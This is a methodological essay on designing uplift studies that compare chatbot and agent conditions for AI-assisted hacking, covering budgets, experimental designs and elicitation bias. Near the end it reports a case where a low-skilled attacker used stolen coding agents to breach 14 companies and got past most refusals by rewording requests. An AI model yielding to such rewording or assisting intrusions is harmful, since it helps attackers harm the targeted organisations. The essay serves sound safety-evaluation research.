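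**Participant time** is usually the best basis for matching chat and agent conditions in an uplift study, because a person's hours are scarcer than tokens and people use agents largely to save time. Researchers must decide whether to count hours of attention or elapsed hours, since an agent can work overnight while the participant sleeps. The two are the same in a supervised session of fixed length.

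Equal token budgets make sense when researchers compare models running alone in the same scaffold. They are misleading when researchers compare chat with an agent, because the participant's reading and typing use no tokens. Some scaffolds also use twice as many tokens as others for the same result.

The dollar cost of a run matters if the question is what a poorly funded attacker could afford. *Beyond Success Rate*, which evaluates offensive and defensive security agents, argues that benchmarks should measure economic efficiency alongside success. But converting token counts into dollars is error-prone. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* examines an estimate that one 100-million-token attempt with Mythos Preview cost $12,500. That figure was calculated using the output price of $125 per million for every token, although input tokens cost $25 per million. AISI later reported a cost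 of about $85 for a run of the same size with a different model.

If people are paid, their wages are the largest cost, and model charges leave them out. At $30 an hour, a chat attempt in the example costs $122 in total and an agent attempt costs $40, so the price of one chat attempt would buy three agent attempts, and the agent would be ahead again. METR recommends that measures of expenditure include all costs, not just the model charge. Efficiency also changes between models. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the newer model's successful runs cost much less than GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same assumed price per token.

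Matching the number of attempts removes the agent's speed advantage, so it suits the narrower question of whether an agent helps more per attempt. This is hard in practice because chat participants rarely work in clear attempts. If someone abandons an idea halfway through a conversation and returns to it an hour later, that could count as one attempt or several.

Participants in the two arms may use very different amounts of a resource even when the limit is the same. With a ceiling of 50 million tokens in both arms, the agent arm may use 30 million per person and the chat arm less than 1 million. Researchers should report this difference but not adjust the results for it. Token use is partly a result of having an agent, so adjusting for it would remove some of the effect they are trying to measure. If a limit would stop many people in one arm and nobody in the other, researchers should change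 it before the trial starts.

### Reporting a curve with one primary budget

Success curves avoid some of the arbitrariness of a single limit. For each arm, researchers can plot:

*S(t) = participants who have found the flag by time t ÷ all participants in the arm*

People who never find the flag stay in the denominator. This avoids the problem with RAND's speed ratios, which included only those who finished. A single eight-hour session provides the whole curve without extra participants. If the agent arm is 30 points ahead after two hours and 5 points ahead after eight, the agent mostly saves time. If the gap keeps growing, the agent may also be solving problems that chat participants can't.

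Participants need to know their limit in advance, because people pace themselves. METR makes the same point about agents and cautions that results partway through a long run are comparable to those from a short run only if the expected limit doesn't affect the work. The success rate two hours into an eight-hour session may therefore be lower than in a two-hour session. METR does not know how large this effect is in practice.

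Researchers can make the same plot with tokens or money on the horizontal axis. It is most informative for comparing two agents or two models. When it compares chat with agents, it mainly shows how differently the arms used their budgets. Each curve should stop where that arm's data stop. For example, if nobody in the chat arm used more than 2 million tokens, the study has no evidence about chat at 20 million.

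To set the token ceiling, a team can run the model alone on practice tasks and check whether success is still rising. McFadyen and colleagues measure the rise over the last doubling of the budget:

*growth per tenfold increase = (success at the ceiling − success at half the ceiling) ÷ log₁₀ 2*

They treat growth below 1 percentage point as a plateau. If success is 57% at 25 million tokens and 60% at 50 million, growth is 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens, and the token limit is still lowering the model's success rate. These runs need not be expensive. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Shorter runs can also help with planning. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive model generations using 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens, but found it hard to predict which new tasks a newer model would solve.

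Cost per success, a measure proposed by Irregular, helps if the team can't afford to reach a plateau. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the token limit is very low, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The limit that minimizes it is economical, but may be too low to show the most a model can do.

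A curve gives researchers many places to compare the arms, which makes it tempting to emphasise the one with the largest gap. They should therefore choose one primary budget and register it publicly before collecting data. For a trial like RAND's, a reasonable registration would specify:

- eight hours of participant time in each arm as the primary budget
- the same token ceiling in each arm, set high enough in the pilot that few participants reach it
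- the same rules for submitting flags, restarting the AI and resetting the target
- the same context window and compaction settings
- success at eight hours as the main result, with the full curves as secondary results

Published evaluations often fail to report even basic limits. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources for the benchmarks in their study, including papers, developers' reports and leaderboards. Of these, 42 gave no token limit, 47 gave no time limit and 28 did not say how many submissions the model could make.

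## Designs that keep the model fixed and vary the interface

A fixed-model design gives every AI arm the same model version and settings. This removes the model effect from the comparison, but the arms can still differ in everything else. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to either a coding agent or a chatbot, both running GPT-4.1 in the same editor. The agent could edit the student's files. The chatbot couldn't see them, refused requests for anything beyond help with syntax, and wrote at most five lines of code at a time. Students with the agent built a more accurate website in less time.

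The researchers restricted the chatbot to make the people using it write their own code. The study therefore compares an agent with a deliberately limited chatbot, and the gap would probably have been smaller with ordinary GPT-4.1 chat.

Researchers can get closer to a true match with four designs. The sample sizes below assume 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the stated size) and a two-sided 5% test (a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none).

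| Design | Procedure | What it estimates | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | Each arm has one more component than the one before | What each component adds, in that order | About 320 in four arms, for a step from 20% to 40% |
| Factorial | Each group gets a different combination of components | Each component's effect, and how it depends on the others | About 640 in four groups, for a 20-point interaction |
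| Crossover | Each person works in both conditions, on different tasks | The difference between two conditions for the same people | About 40 to 80, with two sessions each, for 20% versus 40% |
| Agent-only condition | The agent attempts the same tasks with no participant | What the person adds to the agent | None beyond the agent arm |

### A ladder from chat to a full agent

A ladder for hacking uplift could have these arms, all using the same model:

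1. **Chat:** the participant runs every command.
2. **Chat with a shell:** the model can run one command on the workstation after each message, then waits for the next message.
3. **Agent loop:** the model has the same shell, tools and token limit, but continues until it finishes or reaches the limit.
4. **Full product:** a commercial agent runs the same model with its own system prompt, context handling, sub-agents and safeguards.

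On the practice machine, the model in the chat-with-a-shell arm could list the services by itself, but the participant would have to tell it to examine one. The agent loop would do so unprompted, so comparing these two arms measures the benefit of the AI continuing without a person. The benefit of not having to copy commands is the difference between chat and chat with a shell. The last step measures the effect of everything the vendor has built around the model. Approval settings should be the same in every arm where the AI can run commands, or differences in permissions will also affect the results.

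The number of people required depends on the two success rates, *p₁* and *p₂*:

*people per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% takes about 79 people per arm. Two arms therefore need 158 people, almost exactly the size of RAND's chatbot trial, and four arms need 316. Testing all three steps also makes a false positive more likely, and a simple correction for this raises the requirement to about 105 people per arm.

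Many interface studies are far smaller. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) describes a trial of one interface change. All 16 participants used the same coding agent, tasks and logging software, and half also had a panel showing the agent's changes as a graph. This design isolates the panel's effect, but with eight people per arm, a study scored by flags captured could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise in the success rate from 20% to nearly 80%.

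### How closely two interfaces can match

A step that seems to change only one variable can easily change a second. For example, the model might receive a description of the same shell in one format in the chat window and in another in the agent loop.

Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, measured how much the format matters by itself. They offered agents the same actions in two forms. One followed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that presents tools as named operations with structured arguments. The other used typed commands, as at a command line. Software translated both into the same underlying actions and carried them out in the same way, and each pair of runs had the same model, starting state and budget. Six models attempted 334 tasks in three simulated environments. These are the scores of three of the models in two of the environments:

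| Model | Household tasks, MCP | Household tasks, command line | Online shopping, MCP | Online shopping, command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1 | 56.7 | 64.4 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.2 | 56.7 | 83.3 | 84.5 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 95.5 | 99.3 | 83.5 | 83.0 |

Qwen3-14B completed 49 fewer of the 134 household tasks with MCP, a difference far too large to be chance. But it did slightly better with MCP on the shopping tasks, and Gemini did better with MCP on the household tasks. So neither format is better in general, and a result from one model may not hold for another.

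The Qwen result is also the most extreme of the 18 comparisons. The two formats were less than 6 points apart in 14 of them, and always less than 4 points apart for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, generally the strongest model. A team using a capable model might see little effect from format, but it can avoid any such effect by giving the model identical tool descriptions in both arms.

Matching is much harder with finished products. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, also compared MCP with the command line, using existing agent software and one programming task. They had 13 pairs in which the same model in the same scaffold completed the task both ways. MCP used from 0.43 to 29 times as many input tokens as the command line, and they called the comparison inconclusive. Most configurations ran only once, so some of that spread is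 chance, but it still matters for a trial with a token limit.

Researchers can also start with the complete interface and remove components. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) describes a ladder of six agent interfaces, but its main results come from comparisons of individual features, several of which removed one feature from the full version. Within each comparison, Wang used the same task, starting state, model, control software and deliberately introduced fault. When an operation was interrupted, agents that could resume it recovered in all 72 matched pairs, while agents without that feature recovered in none. Letting agents check the real outcome reduced false final reports by 27.8 percentage points on average, though the benefit varied a lot among the three models.

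These figures measure a feature's effect when the relevant fault occurs, but not how often the fault occurs in ordinary use, so they can't predict the effect on a hacking exercise where connections rarely drop.

### Why the order of the steps matters

A component's measured effect can depend on whether researchers add it to a bare interface or remove it from a complete one. In a hypothetical study, every participant uses the same model, and the researchers vary whether the AI can run a shell and whether its token budget is low or high.

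| | Low budget | High budget |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot run a shell | 20% succeed | 25% succeed |
| AI can run a shell | 35% succeed | 60% succeed |

Having both the shell and the high token budget raises success by 40 points. A ladder that adds the shell first would attribute 15 of those points to the shell and 25 to the budget, while one that adds the budget first would attribute 35 to the shell and 5 to the budget. Both splits are correct, because the shell adds 15 points at the low budget and 35 at the high one, perhaps because an agent can use millions of tokens and a person copying commands can't.

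The difference between those two values is the interaction:

*interaction = (60 − 25) − (35 − 20) = 20 points*

Averaging over the two orders gives the shell 25 points and the budget 15, which add up to the total of 40. This is a fair way to divide the credit if a single split is needed, but it is a poor guide to a particular decision. For example, a provider that already limits users to a small budget wants to know the effect of the shell at that budget, which is 15 points.

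A factorial design randomly assigns people to all four combinations, so it can estimate every number in the example. Estimating the interaction is expensive because chance affects all four success rates:

*people per cell = 7.85 × (sum of p(1 − p) over the four cells) ÷ interaction²*

With the invented figures, this gives 7.85 × 0.815 ÷ 0.04, or about 160 people per cell and 640 in all. Detecting an interaction half as large would take roughly four times as many people.

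Estimating the shell's average effect takes far fewer participants than estimating the interaction, because everyone in the study contributes to the comparison between shell and no shell. About 26 people per cell, or 104 in total, would be enough to detect the 25-point average. A mid-sized factorial with 160 participants would very probably detect this effect but would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the interaction. If researchers then reported "no significant interaction", readers might wrongly conclude that the shell helps equally at any budget. Reporting the estimated interaction with its margin of error avoids this.

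### Running fewer combinations

Wages alone would cost about $154,000 for 640 people working eight hours at $30 an hour, and each extra component doubles the number of combinations. A partial factorial saves money by testing only some combinations, but researchers can then mistake an interaction between components for the effect of another component.

Suppose the team adds a third component, a file in which the AI keeps notes between conversations, and suppose the file has no effect at all. Testing everything would take eight cells. A standard half-size design uses four:

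| Shell | High budget | Notes file | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 35% |
| No | Yes | No | 25% |
| No | No | Yes | 20% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 60% |

The two cells with the notes file average 40%, and the two without it average 30%. The useless file appears to add 10 points because it shares a cell with the effective combination of shell and token budget. A partial factorial is therefore reasonable for components that are unlikely to interact, but not for a shell and a token budget.

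Dropping whole components often makes more sense after a pilot in which agents work alone. Shi and colleagues show how much testing is possible without participants. They split the interface into three parts: how it describes the available actions, how the model has to write its response, and how it reports results. They tested all eight combinations of MCP and command-line versions in 338 situations, collecting eight responses per combination in each situation, or 21,632 in total. The interactions were large. One three-way interaction changed the share of acceptable actions by 37.8 percentage points, so the joint effect of two parts depended heavily on the third.

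For an uplift study, a team could run its agent 20 times on each candidate task at both budgets. The team is unlikely to learn much about the budget's effect from a task that the agent almost always solves at the low budget or never solves at the high one. If the budget makes no difference on any suitable task, the team can use the same budget for everyone and spend its money on a larger sample. At about $10 a run, the average in AISI's tests, 40 runs on each of five tasks might cost around $2,000.

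A pilot like this can't test the chat conditions, because those need someone to run the commands. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using AI agents as additional pilot participants, which could reveal fragile tasks and unintended shortcuts. A second model could play the person in the chat arm, but it would copy every command perfectly and never get bored, so it would probably make chat look better than it is. Paskov and colleagues recommend agent pilots only as a complement to human research.

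### Letting each person try both conditions

In a crossover, each participant works in both conditions, with a different task in each. Half start with chat and half with the agent. The researchers also swap which task goes with which condition, so that an easier task can't favour either one.

Differences in skill matter less here because each person is compared with themselves. If success on the two tasks is uncorrelated, detecting a rise from 20% to 40% takes about 79 people in total, compared with 158 split between two separate arms. With a correlation of 0.5, it takes about 40. Each person has to complete two sessions, so this design reduces participant hours by less than it reduces recruitment.

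*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) compared Aporia, a new coding assistant, with Claude Code, running both on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fourteen participants spent 25 minutes on a task with each assistant, after a 10-minute tutorial on it. The researchers called the products Assistant-1 and Assistant-2 to reduce bias, and an uplift study could easily do the same. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers usually can't hide from participants that they are using AI, and that participants' expectations can affect the results.

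The main weakness of a crossover is that people carry what they learned in the first session into the second. Suppose the true success rates are 20% with chat and 40% with an agent, but people who have already watched the agent work succeed 30% of the time with chat because they know which tools to try. Averaged over both orders, chat scores 25%, and the agent's effect appears to be 15 points instead of 20.

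Researchers can check whether the first session affected the second by comparing people who used chat first with people who used it second. If the two groups differ, the safest option is to analyse only the first session, which is an ordinary two-arm trial. But in a crossover with 79 people, the first session has only about 40 per arm, which gives roughly an even chance of detecting a 20-point difference.

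A crossover therefore suits short exercises that depend on different techniques. Each session also needs a clean target, because leftover progress can help the next participant, as Sperisen and colleagues saw. For an eight-hour attack chain, separate arms are usually better because few people will return for a second full day, and those who do may be unusually motivated.

### Running the agent alone beside the human arms

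An agent-only condition lets researchers estimate what the participant contributes:

*person's contribution = success rate in the agent arm − success rate of the agent alone*

The result can be negative, for example if novices interrupt runs that would have succeeded. For the subtraction to be fair, the agent working alone needs the same scaffold, tools and budget, and the same task description that participants receive. It also needs a fixed reply, such as "continue", in case it stops to ask a question. Repeated runs are no substitute for more tasks, because a hundred runs on three exercises give a precise estimate for those exercises but little information about others.

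The live competition in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* shows why this condition is appealing and why its results are easy to overinterpret. Four agent frameworks, each with three Claude models, attempted the same 17 new challenges as the human teams. The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96.32 in model charges. The researchers conclude that poor prompting by people was often the main obstacle. The chat logs support this to some extent, since novices wrote vague prompts and often repeated a request hoping for a better answer.

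But the participants' assistant offered a range of commercial and open models, while the agents all used Claude, so part of the difference could be due to the model. The second-place score also came from the best of 12 combinations, chosen after the results were in. The competition shows that an agent could outperform most of the teams, but it didn't measure how many more challenges the same people would have solved with that agent.

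*Beyond Chat and Clicks* (Hao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combined a crossover study with agent-only runs. Twelve people worked on four tasks in each of two complicated web tools, one for exploring data and one for building small neural networks. In one tool, each person had DOMSteer, a browser extension that adds guidance to the page, such as highlighted buttons and short explanations. In the other, they had the chat panel of ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. The Atlas agent also attempted all eight tasks by itself, six times.

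| Condition | Correct answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Person with DOMSteer's guidance | 48 of 48 (100%) | 182 seconds |
| Person with Atlas chat | 44 of 48 (91.7%) | 242 seconds |
| Atlas agent alone | 38 of 48 (79.2%) | Significantly faster than both |

The design doesn't support a ranking of guidance, chat and autonomy. The description of the conditions doesn't establish that they used the same model. DOMSteer can run on models from several companies and used GPT-4o to write new guidance during use, while Atlas is a finished product with its own software around the model. DOMSteer led chat by four answers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

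Comparing Atlas chat with the Atlas agent doesn't isolate the effect of the interface either, because nobody was there to catch the agent's mistakes. To estimate that effect, Hao and colleagues would have needed to add a group of people supervising the agent. Running all the conditions on one model would have removed the remaining doubt about whether model differences affected the results.

### Delivering the conditions as planned

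A matched design helps only if participants receive the conditions it describes, a requirement researchers call intervention fidelity. Of the nine challenges for uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discuss, this is the only one they consider native to AI systems of this kind, because a provider can change a model, its system prompt or its filters during a study without telling anyone.

If the model is updated during the study and the update reaches both arms at the same time, the comparison can still be valid, though it then measures the effect of a changing system. If the chat arm finishes in October, an update arrives on 1 November and the agent arm runs afterwards, the two arms have used different versions of the model, and the study no longer has a fixed-model design.

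Both arms should therefore run over the same period. This can conflict with another of the interviewees' suggestions, to schedule the arms at different times so that participants don't share what they have learned. A team can satisfy both by randomly assigning each day to one arm. People who attend on the same day may have similar results, so the analysis has to account for the day.

The interviewees also wanted providers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study and to label every model and configuration clearly. Without such a guarantee, a team can at least request a specific version through an API and give the agent the same few practice tasks every morning. A sudden change in its success or refusals is a reason to investigate. A team can also avoid depending on a provider by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers, as Shi and colleagues did with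 their four Qwen models. However, this narrows the choice of models and may exclude the one that the decision is about.

**Targets and scoring.** Alier Forment and colleagues restored their online code repository before every run, then checked its contents instead of relying on the agent's report. One of their five checks looked for a particular issue number, but each reset created a new number, so no run could pass it and they dropped the check. Wang tested the scoring in advance with cases that should pass and cases that should fail. Doing the same after a reset would catch this kind of error before any participant arrives.

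Equal training time may leave participants less prepared to use an agent than a chatbot, since most people have used a chatbot and fewer have supervised an agent. Researchers can have everyone complete the same practice task with their assigned tool before the study begins. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also recommended measuring people's experience with AI and balancing it between the arms during random assignment.

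Logs can show whether an agent used its assigned interface, which correct settings don't guarantee. Alier Forment and colleagues found that agents often ignored the one they were assigned. To detect this, the researchers removed the command-line login details from the MCP condition, so that an agent trying to switch would get an error. They also sent nearly all requests through a program that recorded which tools the model called, including calls by sub-agents.

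Their own setup caused a subtler failure. One scaffold didn't recognise the way they had written a password in its settings, so the server rejected every MCP call. The records showed no error, and the run looked like an ordinary partial failure. Only the agent's closing message revealed the cause. If the team had left the fault in, runs that failed to complete the task would have accounted for over 40% of spending in the MCP condition. After they fixed it and repeated the runs, the figure was 12.9%. An uplift study could go wrong in the same way if a broken tool in the agent arm made participants look incompetent.

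*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a capture-the-flag competition that accepted solutions from people guiding a model, from autonomous agents and from mixtures of the two. The organisers required complete conversation logs or agent records because a flag alone can't show whether the model or the person solved the challenge. A correct flag didn't count if the records didn't show how the team had found it. Agents and mixed approaches solved more of the challenges that needed repeated testing, but teams chose their own approaches, so the more skilled teams may have preferred agents.

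Participants in a randomised study may also use their tool in unexpected ways. Suppose an agent raises success by 20 points among people who let it run commands, but 30% of the agent arm only ask it questions and gain nothing over chat. The measured difference between the arms is then 14 points, which is the correct estimate of the effect of giving people the agent. Excluding the 30% would not reliably recover the 20 points, because the chat arm has no matching group to exclude. As with refusals, researchers should keep everyone in the main analysis and also report how many people let the agent run commands.

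## How unequal elicitation biases uplift estimates

A comparison between chat and agent can be unfair even when the model, permissions and budget match, because participants may get nearly everything an agent can offer but only part of what they could get from a chatbot, or the reverse. A short formula gives the size of the resulting bias.

### A formula for the bias

An arm's elicitation shortfall is the gap between what its participants achieved and what the same people would achieve if they used their tool well:

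*shortfall = success rate under good use − observed success rate*

Each observed rate is therefore the rate under good use minus the shortfall, and subtracting one arm from the other gives:

*observed gap = (agent under good use − agent shortfall) − (chat under good use − chat shortfall)*

*observed gap = well-elicited gap + chat shortfall − agent shortfall*

Poor use of the chatbot widens the gap and poor use of the agent narrows it. Here is an invented example:

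| | Chat arm | Agent arm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success under good use | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| Observed success | 25% | 48% | 23 points |
| Shortfall | 15 points | 2 points | 13 points |

If 20% of the no-AI arm succeeds, the chatbot appears to give 5 points of uplift when it could give 20, and the agent appears to give 28 when it could give 30. More than half of the observed 23-point gap comes from unequal elicitation. The agent seems to help more than five times as much as the chatbot, but with good elicitation of both it would help only one and a half times as much. A developer might then put safeguards on its agent and neglect a chatbot that could double a novice's chance of success.

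A larger sample does not reduce this bias. With 500 people per arm, the 95% margin of error on the gap would be about 6 points, so the team would report a range of 17 to 29 points, which excludes the well-elicited gap of 10.

The bias can also favor the chat arm. Suppose a team compares a polished chat product with an agent whose scaffold it wrote in a week. With good elicitation, the chat arm could reach 40% and the agent arm 50%, but they reach only 38% and 33%. The observed gap is 10 + 2 − 17, or −5 points, so the agent looks worse than the chatbot even though it could score 10 points higher if both were elicited well.

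If both arms fall 15 points short, the uplift estimates are 5 and 15 points instead of 20 and 30, but the gap between them is still correct at 10 points. A team can therefore compare chat with agents accurately while badly underestimating how much both help.

The no-AI arm can also perform below its potential. If the training for the AI arms includes general tips on approaching the exercises, the no-AI arm needs the same tips, or the benefit of those tips will count as uplift.

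### How difficulty hides or exaggerates the gap

The size of the bias depends on how hard the exercise is. In the example, good use doubles the chat arm's odds of success, from 1:3 to 2:3, and switching to a well-used agent raises them by another 50%, to 1:1. The next table applies the same two ratios to a harder and an easier exercise, assuming for simplicity that the agent arm has no shortfall.

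| Exercise | Chat, observed | Chat, good use | Agent, good use | Observed gap | Well-elicited gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 1.5% | 3% | 4.4% | 2.9 points | 1.4 points |
| Medium | 25% | 40% | 50% | 25 points | 10 points |
| Very easy | 92.3% | 96% | 97.3% | 5 points | 1.3 points |

On the very hard and very easy exercises, a team might conclude that the interface and the training matter little, although both change the odds as much as they do on the medium exercise. The observed gap on the easy exercise is small but nearly four times the well-elicited gap.

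If well-trained people would all solve an exercise with either tool, scores hit a ceiling and the gap between tools under good elicitation is zero. Any gap observed on that exercise then reflects only worse preparation in one arm.

A floor effect can exaggerate the gap between arms when only full completion is scored. Suppose everyone in the chat arm completes four of five stages and everyone in the agent arm completes all five. The completion rates are 0% and 100%, though the chat participants might have finished with a little more practice. Scoring each stage separately would show how close they came, and some experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended measuring sub-tasks for this reason.

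### Where shortfalls come from

Prompting skill can bias the comparison even when random assignment has balanced it perfectly across arms. A chat participant needs a useful question at every step, whereas an agent may need only one reasonable instruction. If most volunteers write poor prompts, this could lower results much more in the chat arm than in the agent arm. The effect may also differ between novices and experts. If poor prompting lowers chat scores by 15 points for novices and 3 for experts, agents' advantage over chat will appear 12 points larger for novices, even if it would be the same for both groups with good prompting.

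Even with equal training time, participants can fall further short of what an agent can do than of what a chatbot can do, because most people start with more chatbot experience. Agents are also harder to set up, since someone has to install the software, log in and give it access to the target. Researchers who do this in advance remove that part of the shortfall. This is reasonable if real attackers would manage the setup themselves, but otherwise it makes the agent look more accessible than it is.

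Poor scaffold tuning often shows up as failures that have little to do with the model's ability. METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines divide failures into three kinds:

| Kind of failure | Example | What evaluators do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the task instructions | Fix it, even during the final test |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on practice tasks, then let it count |
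| Tradeoff | The agent checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Choose either approach |

METR classifies refusals as spurious failures because a small amount of extra training would probably remove them, and it allows evaluators to count a run as a success if nothing but a spurious failure stopped it. That makes sense for estimating what a model could do after modification, but in a study of current products, refusals are part of what users face. A team that removes refusals from its own agent but leaves them in a commercial chatbot lowers the chat arm's results relative to the agent arm's.

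The company that hosts a model can also lower the model's performance, for example by shortening its context or storing its parameters less precisely to save memory. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends comparing early results with published ones to catch this.

Researchers who operate the agent in place of participants can nearly eliminate its shortfall, because they know what a good run looks like and notice when a process has hung, as in RAND's retest. If novices operate the chatbot in the same comparison, the gap between agent and chatbot includes the difference between researchers and novices, even if the researchers' prompts contain no security knowledge.

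Researchers also tend to put more effort into tuning the agent because it is much easier to test. An engineer can run an agent 50 times overnight, change a setting and repeat the test the next night, whereas every test of a chat arm takes hours of a person's time.

### What should count as good use

The formula requires a definition of good use, and evaluators disagree about what it should be. Some define it as the strongest elicitation anyone could achieve, some as equal effort in each arm, and others as whatever elicitation the attacker in question would manage.

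The AI Security Institute (AISI) generally aims for the strongest elicitation, which its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes as testing models "at the upper limit of their abilities". Researchers following the protocol establish a baseline, run a pilot, keep test material out of the tuning data, and report both the techniques that worked and those that failed. According to AISI, elicitation can improve performance as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

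METR's guidelines set a slightly more modest target, the performance that someone could reach with a plausible amount of further work on the model. METR looked beyond the model as it stood because someone might steal or fine-tune it, a large user base would try many approaches, and a developer might have trained it to fail the specific tests. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

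The case for strong elicitation is that attackers will improve after a model's release. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that studies often conflate how well people use AI now with how well they would use the same model after several years of practice. Release decisions often depend on how well people would use the model after that practice, and a one-day trial with beginners provides little evidence of this.

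AISI's list of elicitation techniques, however, includes giving the model a command line, putting it in an agent scaffold and running several copies together. By that definition, eliciting a chatbot as strongly as possible would turn it into an agent, leaving no chat arm for comparison. Researchers therefore have to decide which components define each arm and apply strong elicitation only to the rest, such as prompts and user training. In an interface study, the command line is part of what defines the agent arm, so it can't be used to improve the chat arm.

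Equal effort is easier to verify, since a team can record the hours it spent on each arm. But equal hours can leave very different shortfalls, and under the formula the gap is unbiased only if the shortfalls are equal. The International Network holds that scoring should always be the same for every model but that prompts and settings need not be, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do. Its guidance does not cover human uplift studies, but the same reasoning applies to them. Both arms should have the same scoring rules, and each should have training materials suited to its tool.

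The modelled attacker is central to the main official text on the subject, the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is voluntary, and developers of the most advanced models can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Appendix 3.2 commits them to state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating a model. They must at least match:

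- the elicitation abilities of the attackers relevant to the risk scenario
- the way people will use the model, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tools

The words "at least" make the attacker's ability a minimum, so a developer can't justify weak elicitation under the code by arguing that most attackers are unskilled. On a natural reading, the second requirement also means that a developer that plans to put its model in an agent could not rely on a chat-only study.

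Under the code, evaluation teams also need enough time, with 20 working days suitable for most risks, and engineering support to find bugs and refusals that would artificially lower the results. Where appropriate, they should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code has no rule for keeping elicitation equal between the arms of a study, so a team could follow all of this for its agent and still give chat participants a five-minute introduction.

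These standards suit different purposes, so they conflict less than they seem to. AISI also uses elicitation experiments to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, expertise and computing resources. For a claim about current attackers, the best standard is the elicitation those attackers would manage, with the strongest elicitation reported as an upper bound. For a decision about release, the upper bound should come first, because the model may remain available while its users improve. Equal effort is most useful for checking the researchers' conduct.

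### How well a low-skilled attacker used agents

A case from June 2026 gives some idea of what an attacker would manage in practice. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that security researchers at OALABS analyzed more than 1,000 agent sessions. The attacker had copied Claude Code and Codex onto someone else's server, whose owner found the files and passed them on.

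The sessions document breaches of at least 14 companies. OALABS found that the attacker often gave only "vague, low-skill prompts" and that the agent supplied much of the structure and execution he seemed to lack. Kashif (2026), in *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*, adds that the prompts were full of typos and that the Claude model was an Opus version, not Anthropic's strongest. The attacker also showed his lack of skill by asking the same agent to edit his CV, which contained his full name.

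This suggests that poor prompting may do little to reduce an agent user's success at breaking into weakly protected systems. A study that used carefully trained participants to model such a user might therefore overestimate the user's prompting skill without greatly overestimating the user's success. Refusals did not stop him for long either. Claude recorded nine policy violations across all the sessions and Codex recorded one, and he got around most of them by rewording his requests.

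The attacker also avoided the setup problem, because his copy of Claude Code had belonged to a software developer and he had several other stolen copies. This makes pre-installing the agent in a study more realistic, at least for this kind of attacker.

In other respects, he was not much like a trial participant. Over 1,000 sessions, he had far more practice and many more attempts than anyone gets in eight hours. He could also choose his targets and move on when one proved difficult, while a participant has to attack the system provided. Fourteen breaches do not give a success rate without the number of companies he tried, and they do not measure uplift because nobody knows what he would have achieved with a chatbot or on his own.

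Breaking in was also only part of the crime. The logs contain no evidence that he made money from the stolen data, and Kashif reports that an attempt to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency failed. The break-ins would have counted as complete successes in a capture-the-flag task, though his shortfall may have been much larger in the later stages.

Researchers learned about this attacker because he was careless, and larger collections of evidence have the same selection bias. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco's Talos group studied prompt histories that hackers had accidentally exposed, and found people of all skill levels using mostly closed models. Careful attackers are probably underrepresented in such data. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes much more skilled use, in a campaign Anthropic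 disrupted in 2025. The operators ran groups of Claude Code instances and left 80% to 90% of the tactical work to them. A study should therefore specify which attacker it models, because "a realistic attacker" could mean either kind.

### Estimating the shortfall

Expert-user runs are the most direct method. The team recruits people who use the tool every day but know no more about security than the participants, and gives them the same exercises. If 40% of expert chatbot users succeed, compared with 25% of the chat arm, the chat arm's estimated shortfall is 15 percentage points. People who are good with AI often know more about computers, so researchers should test the recruits' security knowledge first.

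Small groups of experts give very rough estimates. If 8 out of 20 succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%, so the chat arm's shortfall could be anywhere from zero to 39 percentage points. With 100 experts and the same success rate, the interval narrows to about 30% to 50%.

Randomly assigning extra training avoids having to find comparable experts. Half of each arm could receive the standard introduction and the other half a full day of practice. The difference between the halves would show how much of the shortfall a day of practice removes. But detecting a rise from 25% to 40% in the chat arm would take about 150 people in each half, nearly as many as took part in RAND's whole trial. A cheaper alternative is to measure AI skill before the study and compare skilled with unskilled users in the same arm, though these groups may differ in other ways.

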